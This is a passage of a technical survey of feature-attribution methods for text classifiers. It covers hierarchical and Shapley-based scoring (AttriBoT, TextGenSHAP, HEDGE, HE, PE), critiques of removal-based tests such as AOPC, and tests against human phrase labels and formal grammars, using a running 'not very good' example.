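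TextGenSHAP needs many more runs than AttriBoT because it uses random orders. With 100 orders, scoring every word of the 500-word document would take 50,000 runs. If one paragraph and then one sentence passed the threshold, the three rounds would take 500, 900 and 2,800 runs, or 4,200 in total.

Enouen and colleagues timed the methods on ten documents, using 100 orders and one A100 graphics card. Ordinary Shapley values took 12 to 20 hours per example for two sizes of the T5 language model. The hierarchy reduced this considerably, and storing the model's earlier answers brought it down further, to about an hour or less. A single pass checks whether the next altered input leads to a stored answer, so the model doesn't have to write that answer again word by word. With only ten orders, explaining an answer of the larger model took five minutes instead of two hours.

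The smaller number of orders seems to be enough for ranking documents. In a test that used the scores to reorder search results, a measure of recall rose from 84.2 without the scores to 87.5 with ten orders and 88.5 with 100. However, ranking the documents by attention weights gave 88.4 with much less computation.

### What the pruning can miss

AttriBoT's pruning relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. This property, called additivity, fails even for a phrase as short as "not good". Liu and colleagues tested it with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require information from several paragraphs, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the paragraph scores and the sums.

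That correlation is high, but the test is easy. Most paragraphs in HotpotQA are irrelevant to the question, and when a paragraph has one decisive sentence, the two numbers are almost bound to agree. The result also covers only interactions within a paragraph, so it doesn't show whether sentences in different paragraphs depend on each other.

Suppose the redundant words "superb" and "wonderful" from the earlier example appear in the second and seventh paragraphs of a long review. Each paragraph then scores 0, and the method discards both. Shapley values would split the credit between the two paragraphs, so a method based on random orders would be more likely to keep them.

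Sentences that have an effect only in combination cause a different problem. Suppose the second paragraph says "My brother promised me a masterpiece" and the seventh says "He was right", and the margin is 3.0 with both and 0 with only one. Removing either paragraph lowers the margin by 3.0, so both rank high. But if the method can keep only one of the two paragraphs, the sentence in it will score 0 in the next step because the other sentence is gone. If the method scored each paragraph by itself, it would discard both immediately.

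Sentences within a paragraph can also cancel out. If a paragraph contains "The acting is superb", which adds 3.0 to the margin, and "The script is dreadful", which subtracts 3.0, removing the whole paragraph leaves the margin unchanged, so the method discards two of the most influential sentences in the review. The additivity assumption holds exactly here, since 3.0 − 3.0 = 0, so even a perfect correlation between paragraph scores and the sums of their sentence scores would not rule out this failure. Adding paragraphs in random orders doesn't help either, because this one has no effect whenever it is added whole.

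AttriBoT also keeps the highest signed scores rather than the largest absolute values. This is reasonable for question answering, where users mostly want to know which passages support the answer. In a mixed review, however, it would discard a paragraph that strongly opposes the predicted class. Ranking by absolute value fixes this but doesn't help with cancellation.

Running the model once more, on only the kept paragraphs, can detect some of these errors. If the margin is far from the margin on the full document, the pruning has removed something important. This check would reveal the loss of "superb" and "wonderful", but not of sentences that cancel each other out, because removing them leaves the margin unchanged. Scoring the sentences in a random sample of discarded paragraphs could find those, and would also show how common the problem is. When a document contains many interactions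 across paragraphs, a method like SPEX, which needs no tree, may be a better choice.

### Sharing computation and using a smaller model

Liu and colleagues report that AttriBoT can be more than 300 times as fast as removing each sentence in turn and rerunning the full model. Only part of this speedup comes from the hierarchy.

Storing activations also saves computation. In a model that processes text from left to right, the activations for the first 29 sentences don't depend on the 30th, so the program can reuse them when it removes the 30th sentence. In theory this halves the computation, but in practice the speed-up was about 1.6-fold. This doesn't work for BERT, because every position can attend to later words.

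The remaining savings come from scoring the sentences with a smaller proxy model of the same family, which is given the large model's answer. On HotpotQA, sentence scores from models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters had correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model. The small model can also be used to select candidates for the large model to score. The ten sentences that scored highest under the 8-billion-parameter model included 85% of those with unusually high scores under the large model.

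These correlations are strong enough to make a proxy useful for screening. But the scores describe the proxy's own behaviour, so they are probably least reliable for behaviour peculiar to the large model, which is often what someone investigating a strange prediction wants to understand. It seems safer to use the large model for the final scoring, as in the second arrangement.

The tests use moderately long texts, with averages of about 1,250 to 4,100 tokens. Liu and colleagues excluded or shortened longer documents so that they could compute the exact scores for comparison. They measure success by agreement with leave-one-out on the full model, so a fast method that discards both "superb" and "wonderful" would count as accurate. All three datasets involve answering questions about a document. Liu and colleagues expect the results to carry over to other tasks, but the favourable and unfavourable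 evidence in a review is usually more spread out, which makes pruning riskier.

### When a generative language model is the classifier

A generative model can classify a review if the prompt asks whether the review is positive or negative. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token instead of a separate logit for each class, so users have to decide which of these probabilities to explain.

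AttriBoT uses the log probability of the whole answer. Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 70% and "positive" 20%, and the remaining 10% goes to other ways of starting the answer. Removing a sentence changes the first two figures to 35% and 10%. The log probability of "negative" falls by 0.69, so the sentence looks important. But "negative" is still 3.5 times as likely as "positive", so the sentence had no effect on the choice between the classes. The difference between the two log probabilities,

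$$m = \log p(\text{positive}) - \log p(\text{negative})$$

doesn't change, and it corresponds to the margin of an ordinary two-class classifier. Enouen and colleagues point out that such contrastive scores require the possible answers in advance. This is a drawback for open questions but not for classification.

If the model writes out its reasoning before the label, we also have to decide whether to keep that reasoning or generate it again when we alter the text. Suppose the model writes "The reviewer found the film not very good" and then "negative". If we remove "not" from the review but keep this sentence, the word is still in the model's input, so its score will be too low. If we generate new reasoning for every altered text, the score includes the full effect of removing the word, but each run takes longer and the results vary between runs.

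The prompt also affects the result. The question and class names define the task, so the method has to leave them in place. AttriBoT keeps the question fixed and scores only the document. The "empty" text is then a prompt with no review, for which the model may already score one class higher. If the margin is 0.8 for this prompt and −1.0 when it includes "not very good", the Shapley values of the three words add up to −1.0 − 0.8 = −1.8. To explain the whole margin, a display has to show the 0.8 as the prompt's contribution.

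The main practical obstacle is access to the model's probabilities. AttriBoT needs the probability of a given answer, which is easy to obtain when the user runs the model, but many commercial services return only text or the probabilities of a few tokens.

TextGenSHAP can work with only the text of the model's answers. It adds the parts of the input in random orders and, whenever the answer changes, credits the new answer to the part just added. For "not very good", suppose the model answers "positive" when the margin in the table of $v$ is above zero and "negative" when it is below. The procedure starts from an empty answer, so the first word added always gets credit.

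| Order of joining | Credit for "positive" | Credit for "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | none | not |
| not, good, very | none | not |
| very, not, good | very | not |
| very, good, not | very | not |
| good, not, very | good | not |
| good, very, not | good | not |

"Not" gets all the credit for "negative", which is sensible. But "very" and "good" each get credit for "positive" in two of the six orders, although their isolated scores are 0.2 and 2.0. The method doesn't distinguish a weak effect from a strong one if both lead to the same label.

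One can recover some of this information by asking for the answer repeatedly, with random token sampling switched on, and counting how often each label appears. If the true probability of a label is 90%, 100 answers estimate it with a standard error of three percentage points, which is larger than many differences between word groups. At 100 answers per altered text, the 382 runs that HE needs for a 20-word sentence become 38,200. For a model that returns only text, scoring a few paragraphs or sentences is therefore much more realistic than building a tree over words.

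## Testing the scores by removing words

Researchers test an attribution method by removing the words it ranks highest and running the classifier again. If the ranking is faithful, the prediction should weaken a lot. They use this test because nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a trained classifier, so there is nothing to compare the method's scores against. The papers on HEDGE, HE and PE all rely on it.

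### AOPC and log-odds

The usual measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Chen and colleagues define it in their HEDGE experiments as the average fall in the predicted class's probability after they delete the top $k$% of the words:

$$\text{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[p(\hat y \mid x_i) - p(\hat y \mid \tilde x_i^{(k)})\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of texts, $\hat y$ is the predicted class, and $\tilde x_i^{(k)}$ is the text $x_i$ without its top-scored words. Higher values are better. Despite the name, this formula gives one point on a curve, not an area.

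For "not very good", the margin of −1.0 gives the negative class a probability of 0.731.

| Words removed | Words left | Probability of "negative" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | very good | 0.047 | 0.684 |
| very | not good | 0.818 | −0.087 |
| good | not very | 0.646 | 0.085 |
| not, very | good | 0.119 | 0.612 |
| not, good | very | 0.450 | 0.281 |
| very, good | not | 0.622 | 0.109 |

Isolated scores, occlusion and Shapley values all rank "not" as the strongest support for the negative class, so all three get 0.684 when we remove one word. The measure uses only the ranking, so it doesn't matter that occlusion gives "not" a score eight times as large as its isolated score. If the test set also contains the review with "superb" and "wonderful", where removing one word changes nothing, the AOPC over the two texts is 0.342.

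The methods differ when we remove two words. Occlusion gets 0.281. It ranks "good" second because removing that word from the full phrase slightly weakens the negative prediction. The other two methods rank "very" second and get 0.612.

Chen and colleagues also report a log-odds score, for which they replace the top-scored words with padding instead of deleting them. The score is the average of $\log(p_{\text{after}}/p_{\text{before}})$ over all texts, where $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the predicted class's probabilities before and after the replacement. Lower values are better. The name is slightly wrong, since the score compares probabilities, not odds. Removing "not" gives a score of −2.7, although the log odds fall by 4.0. The logarithm gives more weight to texts in which the predicted class's probability falls close to zero. For example, a fall from 0.04 to 0.02 counts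 as much as one from 0.8 to 0.4.

### HEDGE: a test of single words

Chen and colleagues removed 20% of the words from SST-2 reviews and from 2,000 reviews in IMDB, another film dataset. The table shows part of their AOPC results.

| Method | LSTM, SST-2 | CNN, SST-2 | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | 0.335 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.134 | 0.060 |
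| Shapley values, 100 samples | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.355 |
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 | 0.411 |

HEDGE has the best result in every column of the table. On SST-2 its lead over the next method is at most 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points of probability, and the table gives no measure of random variation. Its lead on IMDB is larger.

These results test HEDGE's scoring function, as Chen and colleagues say, but not the way it divides a text into a tree. To compare HEDGE with word-scoring methods, they rank only the single words at the bottom of the tree. Those words are the same in every tree over a text, and HEDGE scores each one by running the classifier on that word alone. Any other tree, including a random one, would therefore give the same 0.479.

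### Cohesion

The cohesion score tests the spans by scattering the words of the highest-scoring span through the rest of the text and measuring how much the predicted class's probability falls, averaged over 100 random arrangements per text. With the LSTM, HEDGE scored 0.020 on SST-2 and 0.050 on IMDB, while ACD scored 0.015 and 0.038. The later comparison by Zhang and colleagues also scatters the span's words and measures the fall in probability.

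A difference of 0.005 is half a percentage point, and it may partly reflect the lengths of the spans, because scattering eight words usually disturbs a sentence more than scattering two. Chen and colleagues note that both methods can produce very long top spans. They limited spans to five words in a separate study with human raters, but they don't mention a limit for the cohesion score.

The cohesion score also measures sensitivity to word order, which is different from interaction. In the running example, $v$ depends only on which words are present, so scattering "very good" would leave the margin at −1.0 and give a cohesion score of 0, even though the two words interact. HEDGE's much higher score for BERT (0.124 on SST-2) could mean that BERT relies on phrases, as Chen and colleagues conclude, or only that it reacts strongly to scrambled text. Scattering a random span of the same length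 would help distinguish these explanations.

### HE: selecting words from groups

Ju and colleagues do use groups in their test of HE. They explained BERT's predictions on SST-2 and on 1,000 examples from MNLI, the sentence-pair task. They removed 10% or 20% of the words, by padding or deletion, which gives eight AOPC values per method. The table shows the averages in percentage points. Some of these averages changed between the preprint and the 2023 published version.

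| Method | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| ACD | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| HEDGE | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| LIME | 56.2 | 62.5 |
| HE | 62.8 | 63.6 with leave-one-out, 68.5 with LIME |

In the preprint, HE was 6.6 points ahead of LIME. In the published version, HE with leave-one-out is only 1.1 points ahead, and LIME without a tree beats it in three of the four MNLI tests. HE with LIME is still 6.0 points ahead.

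That lead depends partly on how Ju and colleagues chose which results to report. They regard LIME scores from different layers of the tree as not comparable, because the scores come from separate linear fits. They therefore calculated AOPC separately for each layer and reported the best of up to ten layers. To make the comparison fair, they also reported the best of ten runs for plain LIME. But repeated runs of LIME differ only by sampling noise, while the layers contain different word groups, so choosing among layers probably raises the result more. Choosing the layer on one set of texts and testing it on another would avoid this problem.

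Testing groups also requires a rule for turning their scores into a list of words to remove. The preprint divides a group's score equally among its words. If "waste of good" scores 3.0 for the negative class, "good" gets 1.0, although by itself it favours the positive class. The published version instead goes through the groups from the highest score down and skips any group with more words than are left to remove.

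In a 20-word review, removing 20% means removing four words, so no group of five or more words can affect the result. If the tree is a chain that adds one word at a time, like the preprint's example about "pastel colors", at most three of its 19 joins can affect it. The test therefore covers only the lowest part of the tree.

### HE's ablations

Ju and colleagues also compared HE with two altered versions, using leave-one-out scores. One joined groups at random, and the other used interaction to join groups but only adjacent ones. In the preprint, they measured how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell as they padded more words. Random joining did slightly better than single words at some percentages of padded words on SST-2 and no better on MNLI. The adjacent-only version did clearly better than either, and HE, which can also join non-adjacent groups, did best throughout. The published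 version reports the same ranking.

This is better evidence for the groups than the comparison with other methods, because all three versions of HE score groups in the same way and differ only in what they join. It is also easy to see why HE might do well. With leave-one-out, the score of a joined group is

$$\phi(A\cup B) = \phi(A) + \phi(B) - \Delta_{AB}$$

where $\Delta_{AB}$ is the second difference with all the other words present. HE looks for large values of $\Delta_{AB}$, positive or negative, which means it looks for pairs whose joint removal has an effect very different from the sum of their separate effects. For "superb" and "wonderful", the group's score is 0 + 0 + 3.0 = 3.0. HE can find this pair and remove both words, while leave-one-out gives each word a score of 0 and may never select them.

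So HE's groups can capture something real about the prediction that single-word scores miss. But a plain list of strongly interacting pairs would do the same, so the ablation is weak evidence for arranging the groups in a tree. Part of the gain from dropping the contiguity rule may also come from having more groups to choose from, which makes it easier to find one whose removal has a large effect.

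### PE: back to single words

In their test of PE, Chen and colleagues again rank single words. The score of word $j$ is

$$\text{score}_j = \tilde\phi_j - \beta_1 d_{\mathcal B}(e^{\text{sem}}_j, c_{\hat y}) - \beta_2 d_{\mathcal B}(e^{\text{syn}}_j, 0)$$

where $\tilde\phi_j$ is the leave-one-out difference. The first distance is between the word and the point for the predicted class, and the second is the word's grammatical distance from the centre. The tree isn't part of the formula. The table shows AOPC after deletion of 20% of the words, on the film reviews of Rotten Tomatoes and the questions of TREC.

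| Method | Rotten Tomatoes | TREC |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.117 | 0.087 |
| HEDGE | 0.134 | 0.079 |
| HE with leave-one-out | 0.117 | 0.092 |
| HE with LIME | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| PE | 0.352 | 0.220 |

On Yelp, PE scored 0.138 and HE with LIME scored 0.075.

PE's lead is suspiciously large. After deletion of 10% of the words on Rotten Tomatoes, PE gets 0.304 and HE with leave-one-out gets 0.062. Both start from the same kind of word score, so PE's two distances would have to account for the difference. But in PE's ablation, dropping the leave-one-out term hurts performance more than dropping either distance. Ju and colleagues reported 0.429 for HE with leave-one-out on SST-2 at the same percentage, about seven times its result on Rotten Tomatoes, although both datasets contain film reviews and both papers use BERT. PE's lead seems more likely to come from differences in the classifiers or in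 the implementation of HE than from the quality of PE's scores.

Chen and colleagues also chose the distance weights by grid search. If they used AOPC to choose them, PE had an advantage over methods without such settings. Oddly, PE's AOPC with padding on Rotten Tomatoes falls from 0.364 to 0.313 when the share of removed words doubles. This could happen if the additional words counted against the prediction, but then PE shouldn't have ranked them so high.

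In the ablation, the grammatical distance helped slightly more than the distance in meaning. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because TREC's labels depend on a question's grammatical form.

### How much does one value tell us?

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also tested HEDGE and leave-one-out on SST-2, so we can compare three papers that explained BERT's predictions and deleted 20% of the words.

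| Experiments | Leave-one-out | LIME | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE paper | 0.464 | 0.134 | 0.479 |
| HE paper, published version | 0.420 | 0.558 | 0.441 |
| *Logic Traps* | 0.541 | not tested | 0.466 |

HEDGE's results are fairly stable across papers, but LIME is the worst method in one paper and the best in another. Chen and colleagues concluded from their result that LIME can't fully interpret BERT, but the later result makes it more likely that the settings caused LIME's poor result. Leave-one-out does worse than HEDGE in two papers and clearly better in the third. These differences between papers are larger than most of the leads the papers report, so a small lead in a single paper is weak evidence that one method is better.

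AOPC values also depend on the classifier. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses simple models to show that a classifier's inner workings set the highest and lowest values any ranking could reach. If removing any single word leaves the output unchanged because another word repeats it, even a perfect ranking scores 0 for one removal. We therefore can't conclude from HEDGE's scores of 0.479 for BERT and 0.458 for the LSTM that it explains BERT better.

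To correct for this, the paper rescales AOPC using these limits. With two words removed from "not very good", the possible values run from 0.109 to 0.612, so occlusion's score of 0.281 would become about 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper acknowledges that its measure takes a lot of computation, and long texts have too many possible word sets for an exact calculation to be practical.

Every such comparison should include a random ranking. Removing one random word from "not very good" lowers the probability by 0.23 on average, so an AOPC of 0.2 on this text would be worse than chance. The HEDGE and PE tables have no random ranking. On images, *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) finds that common removal tests often fail to distinguish real attribution methods from random ones.

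### A removal test favours scores based on removal

If the test deletes one word, AOPC measures exactly what leave-one-out calculates, so no method can beat leave-one-out on that test, whatever the classifier. Chen and colleagues found in their HEDGE experiments that leave-one-out did surprisingly well, and beat HEDGE when they removed only a few words. They suspected that this was because its way of choosing words matched the measure. Similarly, occlusion in the running example is unbeatable for one word but falls behind for two.

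This is the main criticism in *Logic Traps*, by Ju and colleagues. They argue that AOPC is itself an attribution method, so the test measures the similarity between two methods rather than faithfulness. To show this, they compared leave-one-out, HEDGE and Kim and colleagues' input marginalization, which replaces a word with likely alternatives. They changed only how the test altered the text.

| Method | Delete top words | Replace top words with sampled ones | Pad unimportant words |
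|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Input marginalization | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Higher is better in every column. Each method outperforms the others on the test that most resembles its own way of scoring. HEDGE scores a span by keeping it and padding everything else, so it does best when the test pads the unimportant words.

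Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use such tests to compare attribution methods at all. That seems too strong. A removal test measures how the classifier responds to a change, which is useful to someone who wants to know which words to delete to weaken a prediction. When the test removes several words, the result also isn't fixed in advance, as LIME's lead over leave-one-out in the HE paper shows. But a good AOPC is mainly evidence about removal, and only weak evidence that one method is more faithful in general.

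The published HE paper acknowledges that AOPC tends to favour methods based on erasing words. HE with leave-one-out is one such method, and PE's most important term is also a leave-one-out score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) works on images and directly optimises the curves that removal tests produce. For such a method, a good result on those curves shows that the optimisation worked, but it isn't an independent check of the explanation.

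### Padding, deletion and softer removal

The choice of stand-in affects the test as well as the scores. In the HE paper, L-Shapley, an approximate Shapley method that considers only nearby words, does worse than HEDGE on SST-2 when the test pads 20% of the words (41.0 against 46.7) but better when it deletes them (45.6 against 44.1). We would expect this pattern if the test favors methods that use the same stand-in, because HEDGE computes its scores with padding.

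Even for a linear model, whose weights can be read directly, the best method provably depends on what replaces each input. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) consider the model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Replacing $x_i$ with zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, which is the occlusion score, so occlusion gives the best possible ranking. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to $x_i$, the output changes by $w_i/2$ on average, so ranking by the weight $w_i$ alone is best.

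Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 methods on over 2,000 images and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on what replaced the removed parts. Insertion, which starts from an empty image and adds the top-ranked parts, gave more stable rankings. But 80% of its score came from images that were still unlike normal ones, so stability alone doesn't make the test trustworthy. A recent study of breast scans, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), likewise found that the order of its two best methods depended on the replacement.

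Removing some words and leaving others intact can make a text unnatural, so some newer tests for language models use a softer form of removal. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a framework for comparing explanation methods, uses soft tests for this reason. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines soft tests that keep a word's vector with a probability equal to the word's score and otherwise set the vector to zero.

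This introduces a new bias. Suppose one method scores the words of "not very good" at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and another at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. Both rank the words the same way, but the test keeps 2.1 words on average for the first method and 0.9 for the second. The first can look better just because the model sees more of the text. Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that the test keeps the same expected number of words for every method. In their tests on Llama and Mistral models, their method did well when the test removed important words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept them.

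### Removing words or keeping them

AOPC at a single percentage is the same calculation as comprehensiveness, which measures how much the prediction falls without the selected words. Sufficiency measures how much it falls when the model receives only the selected words, so a lower value is better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these measures can rank two explanations in opposite orders.

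In the running example, comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank "not very" and "not good" differently. Removing "not very" lowers the probability of the negative class by 0.612, while removing "not good" lowers it by only 0.281, so "not very" scores better on comprehensiveness. But keeping only "not very" lowers the probability by 0.085, to 0.646, while keeping only "not good" raises it to 0.818, so "not good" scores better on sufficiency.

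The removal test gives "not very" the higher score because removing those words leaves "good", which alone makes the prediction positive. So AOPC can lower an explanation's score for including a word whose effect another word reverses, which is a serious drawback when the aim is to explain negation.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that anyone choosing a test has to justify it by what the explanation is supposed to represent and what people will use it for. In hierarchical attribution, a join is meant to show that two groups of words have an effect together. Neither removing nor keeping a single set of words measures that joint effect directly.

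### A test for the groups

A test of the grouping itself should hold the scoring method fixed and change only the tree. One could predict the classifier's output for altered texts that aren't in the tree by adding up the isolated scores of the largest groups whose words are all present. For the text "not good", the tree with "very good" has no group consisting of just these two words, so the prediction is −0.5 + 2.0 = 1.5, while the true margin is −1.5.

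| First join | Predicted margins for the other two pairs | True margins | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| very, good | "not very" −0.3, "not good" 1.5 | −0.6, −1.5 | 9.09 |
| not, very | "very good" 2.2, "not good" 1.5 | 3.0, −1.5 | 9.64 |
| not, good | "not very" −0.3, "very good" 2.2 | −0.6, 3.0 | 0.73 |

The tree that joins "not" and "good" does far better than the other two because it contains the strongest interaction. HEDGE's version of AOPC would give all three trees the same result. The test doesn't measure readability, so the best-scoring tree may be harder to read than the one with "very good".

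For longer reviews, the test would need altered texts that the algorithm didn't use to build its tree, preferably with a different stand-in. As a control, it would also need random trees with groups of the same sizes, because larger groups can capture more interactions by chance. The random joining in HE's ablation comes closest to this control, but it doesn't match group sizes.

The test should also include large groups, which AOPC at 10% or 20% leaves out. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) addresses a similar problem for models that predict from groups of features. It notes that ordinary insertion tests don't specify the order in which to add a group's members, and it uses a modified version that gradually enlarges all groups at once. A version for trees could remove whole groups at each level and compare the result with removing random groups of the same size.

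## Comparing the scores with human phrase labels and known grammars

Removal tests measure how a classifier reacts to missing words. Researchers can also compare the attribution scores with answers from another source. For ordinary reviews, these are usually phrase labels from people, who may not read a phrase as the classifier does. A few experiments instead train a model on a known rule and check whether an attribution method finds it.

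### Two correlations

Jin and colleagues compare attribution scores with two references. For words, they train a linear word-counting model and correlate its weights with the scores. They argue that if the linear model is accurate, its weights reflect each word's general importance. For phrases, they use SST-2's human sentiment ratings, which they don't use to train their classifiers.

| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
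|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.627 | 0.663 | 0.723 | 0.565 |
| SCD | 0.548 | 0.602 | 0.715 | 0.566 |
| GradSHAP | 0.507 | 0.599 | 0.702 | 0.540 |
| Direct Feed | 0.201 | 0.489 | 0.680 | 0.559 |
| Occlusion | 0.223 | 0.408 | 0.649 | 0.490 |
| ACD | 0.305 | 0.370 | 0.250 | 0.186 |
| CD | 0.233 | 0.307 | 0.623 | 0.473 |

On BERT, SOC has a clear lead, and CD and ACD do badly. The other differences favour the new methods less. GradSHAP, which combines Integrated Gradients with Shapley values, is additive, yet its phrase score on BERT is within 0.003 of SCD's. When Jin and colleagues average the scores over the whole test set, GradSHAP is slightly ahead, at 0.608 against SCD's 0.607.

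This is surprising in a paper that argues for non-additive scores, but the running example suggests a reason. Suppose people's ratings for the five nodes in the parse of "not very good" match the margins exactly: −0.5, 0.2, 2.0, 3.0 and −1.0. Adding up the words' Shapley values gives −2.22, 0.38, 0.83, 1.22 and −1.0 for the same nodes. These sums all have the right sign, and their correlation with the ratings is 0.83. The ratings don't cover "not good", the pair that no additive method can get right, because it isn't a node in the parse.

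So phrase correlation is a weak test of whether a method captures composition. A stricter test, using ratings that already exist, would measure only the effect of joining two parts. For each join, one would subtract the ratings of the two parts from the rating of the whole phrase, then do the same with the attribution scores. In the example, the differences are 0.8 for "very good" and −3.5 for the full phrase. An additive method gives zero at every join, so it could no longer do well by ranking the single words correctly.

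On the LSTM, Direct Feed, which gives the model only the phrase, is 0.006 behind SOC. SOC's sampling therefore improves the score very little here, though it takes 40 runs of the classifier per phrase instead of one. The published table has no margins of error, and a gap this small could easily be noise.

### Agreement with people or with the model

Direct Feed's scores are the classifier's outputs for isolated phrases, so its correlation of 0.489 measures how well those outputs agree with human ratings. SOC's scores agree better. This may be because BERT handles fragments badly and SOC avoids the problem by supplying neighbouring words. Or averaging over many typical contexts may pull a score towards the phrase's usual meaning, even where the classifier has learned something else. Both effects would raise the correlation with human ratings, so the correlation alone can't distinguish them.

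BERT classifies 92% of the reviews correctly, so it probably also classifies many phrases the way people do. But it can classify a review correctly while misclassifying some of its phrases. The ratings are least useful as a reference for the reviews BERT gets wrong, which are often the ones someone wants explained.

An experiment by Jin and colleagues shows how much a score's agreement with people can differ from its agreement with the model. They trained an LSTM on the usual reviews plus single words with inverted labels, so that it learned to classify "good" as negative when the word appears alone. The model remained as accurate on reviews as before, but Direct Feed's word correlation fell from 0.68 to −0.38 and its phrase correlation from 0.56 to 0.09. SOC and SCD both stayed above 0.60 for words and 0.55 for phrases.

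Jin and colleagues present this as a warning about isolated scores, which rely on the model behaving sensibly on fragments. That seems right if the aim is to explain a prediction about a full review, since the inverted words play no part in it. However, Direct Feed's scores correctly recorded how this LSTM responds to single words. They stopped agreeing with people's labels because the model itself had stopped agreeing with them. With a real classifier, nobody would know whether a low correlation came from a bad method or from unusual behavior in the model.

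Checks against intuition have the same weakness on a smaller scale. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) splits the joint effect of two words into a part that needs both words (synergy), a part that either word could supply (redundancy) and a part unique to one word. In a sentiment transformer, "not bad" shows strong positive synergy, "horribly bad" shows redundancy, and the effect of "really bad" comes from "bad". These results are plausible, but they cover only three phrases, chosen because the expected answer was obvious. "Not bad" also has some negative redundancy, which is more informative because it reflects the model's association of both words with negative sentiment.

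### Training a model on a known grammar

Jumelet and Zuidema control what the model learns. They write a formal grammar, a set of rules that generates strings of symbols, and train a network to distinguish valid strings from strings with one small error. They use only networks that classify every string correctly in both the training and test sets. Such a network must relate the pairs of symbols that the grammar links, although nobody knows exactly how it does so. An interaction method succeeds if it gives those pairs the strongest interactions.

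They use three languages. In the simplest, the Identity Rule language, the first two symbols must be the same and the rest are random, so "aabcb" is valid and "cabcb" isn't. Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, writes its grammar as

$$S \to x\,x\,A, \qquad A \to x\,A \mid \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is a, b or c, and $\varepsilon$ ends the string. The second language, Dyck-2, consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, such as "([])". In the third, each string is a palindrome whose second half uses a separate alphabet, as in "abBA". The strings have at most 20 symbols, and the networks have a single layer with 20 hidden units. The published scores are for LSTMs, but transformers gave similar results.

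The measure is the average relative rank:

$$\text{ARR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal I}\frac{R(\Gamma_i)_j}{N-1}$$

Here $\mathcal I$ is the set of pairs that the grammar links, and $N$ is the length of the string. $R(\Gamma_i)_j$ ranks symbol $j$ by the strength of its interaction with symbol $i$, from 0 for the weakest to $N-1$ for the strongest. A perfect method scores 1, and random interactions score about 0.5.

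### Why the stand-in decides the result

Jumelet and Zuidema combine each method with several stand-ins for the missing symbols, which they call baselines. The choice of baseline matters a lot, as the string "([])" shows. Let $v$ be 1 for a valid string and 0 for an invalid one, and suppose a bracket is "removed" by swapping it for the other type. The second difference is computed with the other brackets left in place. Swapping both outer brackets gives "[[]]", which is valid, while swapping only one of them gives an invalid string, so the second difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Swapping both opening brackets gives "[(])", which is invalid, so their second difference is only 1, lower than that of the matching pair.

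If we replace the brackets with vectors of zeros and the network classifies every damaged string as invalid, all pairs get 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and no method based on these outputs can find the matching bracket.

| Method | Brackets, zeros | Brackets, swapped type | Brackets, sampled to fit | Palindromes, zeros | Palindromes, valid strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.472 | 1.000 |
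| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.472 | 0.999 |
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.450 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | not run | 0.505 | 0.693 |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | not run | 0.356 | 0.439 |

The real networks behave like the small example. The methods mostly score close to chance when zeros replace the removed symbols, but both Shapley-based indices are almost perfect with a suitable stand-in. As Jumelet and Zuidema acknowledge, this stand-in works only because the researchers know the grammar. The results in the third column are more encouraging for ordinary text because that approach samples replacements that fit the remaining symbols, which requires only data from the language. For English, a masked language model could supply the replacements, as in Kim and colleagues' method.

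In the Identity Rule language, the Shapley interaction index scores 1.00 whether the replacements come from valid or invalid strings. Archipelago scores 1.00 with invalid strings but only 0.24 with valid ones. The index ranks the right pair first in both cases because the second difference is positive for the first two symbols and 0 for every other pair. Changing one of the first two symbols to a random letter leaves the string valid a third of the time. Changing both to symbols from a valid string always leaves it valid, so the second difference is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. Changing both to symbols from an invalid string never leaves it valid, so the second difference is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 0 = 1/3.

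Group ablation's perfect scores deserve some suspicion because its formula is just the pair's occlusion score. Swapping the types of a matching pair of brackets keeps the string valid, so that pair scores 0, while other pairs score 1. The formula as printed would rank the matching bracket last, so the experiment seems to have used the opposite order. If so, the method identifies a bracket's partner by finding the one bracket whose replacement makes the string valid again, which depends on using a replacement that preserves the grammar.

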